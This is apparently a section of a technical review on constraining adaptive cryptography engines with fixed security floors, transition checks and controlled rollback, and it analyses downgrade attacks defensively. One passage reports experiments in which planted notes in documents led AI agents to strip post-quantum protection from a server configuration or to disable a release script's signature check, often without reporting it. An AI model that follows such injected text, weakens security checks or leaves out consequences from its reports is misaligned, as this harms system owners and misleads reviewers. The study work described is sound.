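Designers put a separate component between the engine and the system it configures. The component checks each proposed setting against a rule that the engine can't change, and blocks settings that break it, even when an attacker has completely fooled the engine. This check is needed because training can make bad choices rarer and testing can show how often they still happen, but neither stops a bad choice from taking effect.

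### A floor that depends on the data

The basic rule of this kind is a security floor. Strength has several parts, such as the encryption, the signatures and the key lifetime, so a list of approved settings usually works better than a single number. Let $A(d)$ be the settings that people have approved for data of class $d$. If the engine proposes $a$, the system uses

$$a' = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a \in A(d),\\ g(d) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

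where $g(d)$ is a replacement that also belongs to $A(d)$. Researchers call a component that applies such a rule a shield. An attacker who controls every reading the engine receives can still obtain only a setting from $A(d)$.

This guarantee is only as reliable as $d$. Suppose a hospital server runs AHAF with a floor that permits classical protocols whenever processor load passes 90%. An attacker who floods the server would lower both the floor and the engine's choice. A floor based on the data would not change, because a patient record that must remain secret for 30 years needs the same protection however busy the server is.

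Some data need less protection, and the floor can reflect this without using any telemetry. For example, a warning that the car ahead is braking needs a signature but no lasting secrecy, because every vehicle nearby may read it and it is useless after a few seconds.

Noetzold and colleagues base their minimum requirements partly on the kind of service. Services marked "critical-control" must use post-quantum or hybrid protection, while those marked "telemetry" may use classical algorithms to meet strict latency budgets. In the pseudocode, however, the component that sets these constraints has two inputs, a set of flags that the transaction itself carries and the feature vector that the engine also uses, which includes recent delays and failure rates.

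The loop checks that a transaction is well formed but doesn't check who set its flags. If an attacker could relabel a control message as telemetry, the floor would drop before the engine made any choice. It would be safer to use the service's authenticated identity to look up the data class in a register that only administrators can edit.

Engines that isolate machines need a different limit, because their worst mistakes can be too drastic. A shield could let the engine isolate two machines an hour, require approval for more, and forbid isolating the critical server. That ban also helps an intruder who reaches the server and then knows that the engine can't isolate it.

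### Limits on averages

A shield checks every decision. Constrained reinforcement learning instead trains the engine to keep violations rare on average. Noetzold and colleagues describe such limits as "hard safety constraints". In the simplest case, $V_t$ is 1 if decision $t$ breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, and training must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[V_t] \le \ell,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the decisions that policy $\pi$ makes and $\ell$ is the permitted rate.

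With $\ell$ at 1%, an engine that makes 30,000 decisions may break the rule about 300 times, and the limit doesn't restrict which 300. If a hypothetical hospital device accounts for 300 of the sessions, all of its traffic could go out with weak protection while every other device complied, and the average would still be 1%. An attacker who can choose when to disturb the engine would try to concentrate the allowed violations in the sessions that matter most. The average also describes the engine's behavior under training conditions, which an attacker changes.

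The usual training method subtracts $\lambda V_t$ from the reward and adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ after each batch:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat V - \ell)\big).$$

Here $\hat V$ is the violation rate in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises only after the engine has exceeded its limit, so the increase can't prevent the violations that triggered it.

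Noetzold and colleagues' ordinary reward offers little protection by itself. It weights rule violations between 0 and 0.2 and failures between 1 and 5. Even with the highest weight for violations and the lowest for failures, a failed handshake reduces the reward five times as much as a violation scored as 1. An engine that learned from this reward alone would therefore break a rule to avoid losing a connection.

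The negotiator rejects prohibited settings at each decision, so the design doesn't rely on the reward alone. Limits on averages suit quantities such as energy use, where a good hour can offset a bad one, but not secrecy, because an attacker who has recorded a weak session keeps that recording however strong later sessions are.

### Forcing the fallback

When the negotiator rejects a proposal, the fallback activates, so an attacker would next want to know what the fallback will accept. In the published loop, the fallback's alternative goes to the cryptographic module without a second check by the negotiator. The fallback procedure receives the constraints, so a careful programmer could make it respect the floor, but nothing outside the procedure enforces this.

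Noetzold and colleagues call the fallback safe and conservative, but they also describe failures that "force a downgrade to FALLBACK_AES" and acknowledge that failures may lead to less secure configurations or aborted sessions. Their example of the fallback uses a 128-bit key, while the engine's regular AES options use 192 or 256 bits. The key's length matters less than how the two machines agreed on it. If they used an elliptic-curve exchange, a future quantum computer could recover the key from recorded traffic.

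A telemetry service may use classical algorithms, so a forced negotiation failure could weaken its setting without breaking any rule. For a critical-control service, the same fallback would violate the floor, so the system has to abort the session or break its own rule. Noetzold and colleagues included deliberate negotiation failures in their robustness tests, but they don't report how often the fallback produced a weaker setting.

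An attacker may only need to delay the negotiation, not make it fail completely. The engine's state includes the retries and time left for negotiation, which influence whether it can safely propose a slow option. Delaying the first attempt uses up some of that time, so the engine may propose a lighter option, in which case the negotiation succeeds and no alert goes out.

Both openings close if every alternative, including the fallback, must pass the same check as the original proposal. When no permitted setting works, the system refuses to send the data or stores the data to send later. An attacker who forces failures then causes an outage, but an attacker who can drop packets can usually cause one anyway.

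Some messages, such as fire alarms, should not be refused, so administrators should decide in advance which protection the system may give up to send them. Sending a fire alarm signed but unencrypted is better than suppressing it, and much better than accepting unsigned alarms from anyone.

### CAAP's transition protocol

Even an approved setting can cause trouble if two machines don't adopt it together. Sengupta and colleagues designed a protocol to coordinate the change, and they say it also protects against downgrades.

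1. The sender writes a message containing a new version number, a hash of the current context and a nonce, which is a value that it uses only once.
2. It signs the message with the scheme now in use.
3. The receiver verifies the signature. It also checks that the version number is not lower than the current one, that the hash matches its own, and that the nonce is new.
4. If everything passes, the receiver returns a signed confirmation and both sides switch. If any check fails, both keep the old setting.

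These checks work well against someone who tampers with messages. Changing the version number invalidates the signature, and resending an old message fails because its nonce has already been used.

Protection against a fooled engine depends on what the version number means. If it ranked the four profiles by strength, a vehicle could move up at most three times. At the reported 4.3 switches a minute, it would reach the strongest profile in about 42 seconds and stay there permanently. A vehicle that keeps switching at that rate makes about 258 changes an hour, so the version numbers in the experiments can't have ranked the profiles by strength.

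The number may count changes, so that each switch gets a higher one, or it may identify a software release that all four profiles share. A switch passes the check in either case, because the rule accepts an equal or higher number. A fooled engine can therefore propose a weaker profile, sign the proposal correctly and have it accepted.

The accompanying theorem doesn't rule this out. It states that no realistic attacker can cause a switch to a version below the one negotiated, but its proof, like the one for TLS 1.3, takes the engine's output as given, here the version the optimiser has proposed. In experiments testing the same property, the protocol accepted upgrades and rejected messages with outdated version numbers.

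A small change would separate the two jobs that the version number now has to do. If $n$ is the number of the last accepted change, the receiver should accept change $n'$ to profile $a'$ only if

$$n' > n \quad\text{and}\quad a' \in A(d).$$

The first condition stops replays, and the second stops profiles below the floor. Each vehicle would check its own copy of $A(d)$, so fooling the sender's engine would not be enough.

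The context hash can also block upgrades when the two vehicles' readings differ slightly, and rounding the readings doesn't fully prevent this. In an invented example, both vehicles round each measurement to a whole step before hashing, and their raw readings differ by 0.3 of a step. The two readings will round to different values about 30% of the time. With five such measurements, all five match in only $0.7^5$, or about 17%, of attempts. Most upgrades would then fail with no attacker present, and an attacker who disturbs one vehicle's reading by a full step could block every upgrade.

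Coarser rounding would help, but a better remedy is to use different checks for moves to stronger and weaker profiles. A move to a stronger profile needs only a valid signature and a new number. The system could still require agreement on the context before moving to a weaker one, since mistakenly rejecting that move does less harm.

Signing the switching message with the current scheme is also risky. Kyber and McEliece can't sign, so this step works only if every profile includes a signature scheme. If the vehicles are switching because someone has broken that signature scheme, the attacker can forge the message. A separate long-term signing key in the vehicle's trusted hardware would avoid both problems.

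The protocol's claim that message loss never leaves the vehicles on different profiles is too strong. If the receiver switches when it sends the confirmation and an attacker drops that message, only the receiver has changed. If the receiver instead waits for another acknowledgement, the attacker can drop that one. This is the two generals problem, which no fixed number of messages solves. A practical workaround is for both sides to accept the old and new profiles for a short overlap, provided that the old one is still above the floor.

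### Testing what clients receive

A floor on the engine's output doesn't guarantee the strength of the resulting connection. In a preprint, Han (2026), in *Nothing Breaks*, separates the protection that a server's configuration declares from the protection its clients actually receive. (This is Yunze Han, not the Han of the network-defence experiments.)

One example uses nginx, a common web server, with two websites at the same network address. The requested site's configuration specifies post-quantum key exchange, and nginx reports the configuration as valid. The visitor still gets a classical exchange because nginx takes this setting from the default site.

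Han compared three kinds of check on 16 changes to web and remote-login servers. Six of the changes removed post-quantum protection for at least one of five test clients. Checking the changed file caught two of the six, and checking the full configuration reported by the server software caught four. Making real connections caught all six, but only with the right test client. A client that supported only post-quantum exchanges missed a case where the server had moved the post-quantum option one place down its list.

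For SSH, the protocol that administrators use to log in to servers, no single test client is enough. Older OpenSSH clients support a post-quantum exchange based on NTRU Prime but none based on ML-KEM. The SSH library for the Go programming language supports the reverse. Suppose a server withdraws one of the two families:

| Test client supports | Server withdraws ML-KEM | Server withdraws NTRU Prime |
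|---|---|---|
| Both | Switches to NTRU Prime, no alarm | Switches to ML-KEM, no alarm |
| ML-KEM only | Alarm | No change |
| NTRU Prime only | No change | Alarm |

Most administrators would choose the modern client in the first row, which detects neither loss. A client that prefers classical exchange to one of the two families raises an alarm only for the other family. Testing with one client of each limited kind catches both withdrawals, but isn't always sufficient. In one web-server test, two clients with identical capabilities got different results because one had sent key material for two options in advance and the other for only one. Han's argument about the two families applies to SSH at the time of the survey, and web clients may already have settled on a single family.

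Han's checking tool took a median of 5.4 seconds to compare two configurations, which is too slow for an engine that reassesses its choice several times a second. But most engines choose from a short list, so a tester can try every entry against representative clients before deployment. Han has not measured how often the tool raises false alarms on real changes or tested it against someone trying to evade it.

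Each machine can also check the algorithm of every live session before sending any data. This works without assuming which clients will connect, but a faulty change will then cause machines to refuse connections.

### Delays, staged rollout and rollback

Engineers can limit the damage from a bad change in other ways, but most of these were designed to catch changes that break something. CAAP switches about every 14 seconds on average. A minimum interval of one minute between changes would stop an attacker from causing constant switching. But if the interval applies to moves to both stronger and weaker settings, a single second of jamming could hold a vehicle on a weak setting for the rest of the minute. Delaying only the moves to weaker settings is better. An attacker can still push the engine to a stronger setting, though, and on a link that lasts less than a minute the engine will never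 return to a weaker one.

In a staged rollout, a few machines receive a change first, and the rest follow if nothing goes wrong. The method would suit Noetzold and colleagues' engine, whose aggregator currently returns each averaged model to all participating sites. But a change that removes post-quantum protection causes no visible fault. As Han points out, the server starts, the tests pass and the clients connect, perhaps a little faster than before. Operators who watched only for errors and delays would approve the change. They also need to count sessions below the required strength, for example by running the new model on recorded requests and comparing its choices with those of the old one.

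Automatic rollback can weaken security by removing a protection. *Policy-Governed Post-Quantum Migration for Legacy Microservices Using Ephemeral Sidecar Architectures* (Jingar, 2026) proposes adding post-quantum protection to old software through sidecars, small helper programs that handle a service's encrypted traffic. The system monitors each connection. If latency rises too far above its earlier level, or a trust score falls too low, the system shuts down the sidecar and returns to classical cryptography.

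An attacker who can delay packets can trigger this rollback. Suppose, for illustration, that a connection normally takes 50 milliseconds and the system tolerates a 30% increase, or 15 milliseconds. Post-quantum protection added 11 milliseconds in Jingar's simulation of 50 services, so an attacker would need to add just over 4 more to get it removed. Rollback took 18 seconds in the simulation, compared with 95 and 120 for two other frameworks. Jingar counts this speed as an advantage, but it would also let an attacker get the protection removed sooner.

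The design's security rules could set a minimum level of security, but its last step adjusts them by learning from a reward, so they have the same weakness as the engine they should restrain. Administrators should keep the minimum fixed and let the system fall back only to settings above it, such as a lighter post-quantum algorithm or an earlier version of the same software.

Rollback can also restore an algorithm that someone has broken since the backup. Restoring a backup from before the attack on SIKE would bring SIKE back, so the list of withdrawn algorithms has to stay outside the configuration that the system restores. Similarly, restoring an old copy of a learned model removes poisoning only if the copy predates the poisoning, and it also discards whatever the engine has legitimately learned since.

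### Who may change the rules

A fixed floor is of little use if the engine, or anyone who controls the engine's account, can edit it. *An Assessment Framework for Application-Level Cryptographic Agility* (Rameshan and Messmer, 2026) examines who controls the choice of algorithm in six interfaces through which programs use cryptography. At the bottom of its scale, developers make every decision. None of the six interfaces comes close to the top, where a central authority sets a security floor for the whole organisation, with minimum requirements that departments can add to but can't weaken.

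| Interface | Who controls the algorithm | Can an existing key change algorithm? |
|---|---|---|
| PKCS#11 (hardware security modules) | Developer | No |
| OpenSSL 3.0 | Developer | No |
| Java Cryptography Architecture | Developer | No |
| Google Tink | Developer | Yes, through a new version of the key |
| AWS KMS | Developer, within access rules | No |
| HashiCorp Vault Transit | Developer, within access rules | No |

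The rating of AWS KMS, Amazon's key-management service, is debatable. Its access rules can restrict which types of key a given user may create or use. Rameshan and Messmer consider this limited governance because an administrator can't specify which algorithms the whole organisation allows. But an administrator could get much of the effect of a floor by applying the same restriction to every user, including the engine. With the other interfaces, the floor mostly has to be enforced by a separate service between the engine and the cryptographic library.

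The framework rates how a system chooses its settings separately from who has authority over them. The highest level on the first scale is for systems that work out the right cryptography from their surroundings, without an administrator specifying anything. A decision engine could therefore score highest for agility and lowest for control.

In NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025, updated June 2026), Barker, Chen and colleagues define agility in a protocol as keeping machines compatible while new algorithms are introduced and preventing the use of vulnerable ones. An engine that can switch to any algorithm on its list, including those that should have been removed, meets only the first part of this definition.

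The history in that paper also shows why floors have exceptions in practice. In 2006, NIST urged US federal agencies to stop relying on signatures made with SHA-1, an ageing hash function, by the end of 2010. Some protocols had to keep allowing it for compatibility, and NIST now plans a complete move away from SHA-1 by the end of 2030. The move from Triple DES to AES took 23 years. An administrator may grant an exception for one old machine, but an engine with that exception on its list can choose it for any machine, thousands of times a day. Each exception should name the device it covers and have an end date.

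On May 1, 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The announcement lists privilege escalation and gaps in accountability among the risks. According to TechInformed, the guidance covers systems that combine language models with tools, data sources and memory, so it applies more directly to operations agents than to a small Q-learning program in a car. The concern about privileges applies to both, so the engine's account should have no permission to edit the floor, the register of data classes or the logs.

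A rule in a language model's instructions is not an outside limit, even when the model usually follows it. Han gave GPT-5.1 a document containing a false but ordinary-sounding compatibility note, and the agent removed post-quantum protection from a server configuration in 40 of 40 runs. Adding a security instruction to the prompt prevented this in all 40 runs. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all 30 attempts without such an instruction. But when a note described the signature check in a software-release script as unreliable, it made the check ineffective in 20 of 20 runs. An outside check that ran the script would have caught the change each time.

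### Approval and lost adaptivity

People can approve changes to the rules, but not every decision the rules affect. Noetzold and colleagues' three-day experiment involved 30,000 decisions. If we assume that a floor rejected 1% of them and that each rejection took a person three minutes to review, there would be 100 reviews a day, taking five hours. Someone who sees a hundred similar requests a day will start approving them out of habit, and an attacker can speed this up by adding harmless requests.

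Approval works better for rare decisions, such as lowering the floor, granting an exception or adopting a retrained model. If nobody answers, the stronger setting should remain. Requiring approval to isolate a machine is harder, because waiting gives an intruder time. The engine could isolate the machine at once for 15 minutes and then reconnect it unless someone extends the isolation.

The reviewer also needs better information than the engine's own explanation. In the signature experiment, GPT-5.1 mentioned the security consequence of its change in none of its 20 reports. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it in 18 of 20 but made the change anyway. Han suggests showing the results of an independent check, from before and after the change, next to the description of the edit.

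The floor reduces the time savings that justified the engine. In Pokharel and colleagues' test, constant full protection took 1.95 times as long as adapting. Suppose 40% of the traffic always needed full protection, the rest could adapt as before, and both kinds would otherwise take equally long to process. The average time would then be $0.4 \times 1.95 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.38$ times that of adapting throughout, which keeps 60% of the saving. At 90%, only a tenth of the saving would remain. An organisation whose data nearly all need the strongest setting would do better to fix that setting and leave out the engine.
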